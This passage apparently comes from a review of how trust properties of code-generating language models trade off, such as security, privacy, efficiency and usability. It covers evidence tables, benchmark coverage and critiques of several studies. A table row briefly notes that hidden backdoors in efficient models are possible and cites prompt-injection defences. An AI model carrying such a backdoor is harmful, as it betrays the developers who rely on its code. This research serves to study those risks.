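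| Security and explainability | Mixed | Weak | Ahlers and colleagues; *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* |
| Security and efficiency | Mixed | Strong that hidden backdoors are possible; weak for ordinary code | Egashira and colleagues; Afrin and colleagues |
| Security and usability | Mixed | Moderate | *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*; Anthropic's sandbox figures |
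| Privacy and explainability | Untested | Moderate evidence of conflict in other models | Oksuz and colleagues |
| Privacy and efficiency | Support | Weak, and the effect is small | Haque and colleagues |
| Privacy and usability | Untested | None from studies of developers | |
| Explainability and efficiency | Conflict | Follows from the methods, which need extra computation | SHAP's repeated runs |
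| Explainability and usability | Mixed | Moderate | Kaufman; *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* |
| Efficiency and usability | Untested | None | |

Three of the seven untested pairs involve usability, probably because studies with developers are slow and expensive. "Mixed" often means the result depends on the method. For example, privilege separation made an agent much less useful, while a sandbox reduced interruptions. Blunt hardening methods can also reduce correctness, which isn't one of the six properties.

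### Attempts to measure many properties at once

General trustworthiness benchmarks leave out much of what matters for code. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys nine areas, including explainability, but its chapter on how the areas interact has no section that pairs explainability with another area.

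| Work | Material | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* | General models | Robustness, privacy and four other areas | Explainability, efficiency, usability |
| Deniz and colleagues | 121 general models | Code security, robustness, privacy and six other areas | Explainability, efficiency, studies with developers |
| *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* | 109 papers, two workshops, 17 software issues | Security, maintainability, running time, memory | Privacy, explainability, robustness to altered prompts |
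| *Beyond Passing Tests* | 628 studies and a new experiment | Correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security of generated code | Robustness of the model, attacks on it, privacy, explainability |

Deniz and colleagues come closest to testing robustness, security and privacy together, but only their security tests use code. The robustness tests use ordinary sentences, and one of the privacy tests checks for memorised email addresses. Privacy had an average absolute correlation of only 0.13 with the other scores, so those scores are of little use for predicting a model's privacy. But a correlation across many models can't show what happens when a developer changes a single model.

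They also report that one kind of distillation cut a robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6. The tests offer only a few possible answers, so guessing would score far above 2.6. The distilled model may have given no usable answer, perhaps because its long reasoning ran past the researchers' limit of 2,048 tokens per response.

*Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, by Sun, Ståhl, Sandahl and Kessler, compares what researchers study with what practitioners want. In its literature review, security accounted for 33.6 per cent of the studies, efficiency for 23.3 per cent and maintainability for 17.2 per cent. The 15 workshop participants, three of whom co-wrote the paper, cared most about maintainability and readability. They suggested that researchers favour certain properties partly because tools exist to measure them. They also saw trade-offs as something to manage according to a project's priorities,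 which can be done with thresholds and weights.

The same researchers then tested trade-offs directly. They took 17 issues that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Claude Sonnet 4 had all solved, and asked each model to redo its solutions with better security, maintainability, speed or memory use. When GPT-4o revised its solutions for security, only two still worked. Asking it for speed appeared to make its code faster but much more memory-intensive, which looks like a clear conflict between the two goals.

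The detailed results cast doubt on this. All 29 of GPT-4o's working revisions ran faster than the originals, whichever quality the prompt had asked for. When the prompt asked for speed, all ten working revisions used between 168 and 223 MB, compared with between 20 and 112 MB for the originals. Small changes to different parts of several projects are unlikely to have such a uniform effect. Different conditions on the test computer more plausibly explain it, and running the old and new versions alternately on the same machine would have helped to rule out that explanation.

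Only 70 of the 628 studies reviewed in *Beyond Passing Tests* checked for side effects by measuring a quality other than the one they were meant to improve. Among results where a technique improved its target quality, nearly three in ten didn't report the effect on correctness. By design, the review does not combine the qualities into one score.

The review's experiment also includes a baseline that most comparisons lack. Many techniques call a model several times, so the experiment compares them with best-of-n sampling, which uses the same number of calls to generate several programs and keeps the one that ranks best. Of 66 techniques tested on Gemma 4 31B, 51 improved their target compared with a single program, but only one clearly beat best-of-n, and 22 did worse. If none of the 66 were better than best-of-n, chance alone would produce one or two apparent successes. This comparison used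 only one model, so other models might benefit more. The result suggests that the hosted team could add a cheap candidate by running the unchanged model several times and keeping the best program, then compare it with the hardened version at the same total price.
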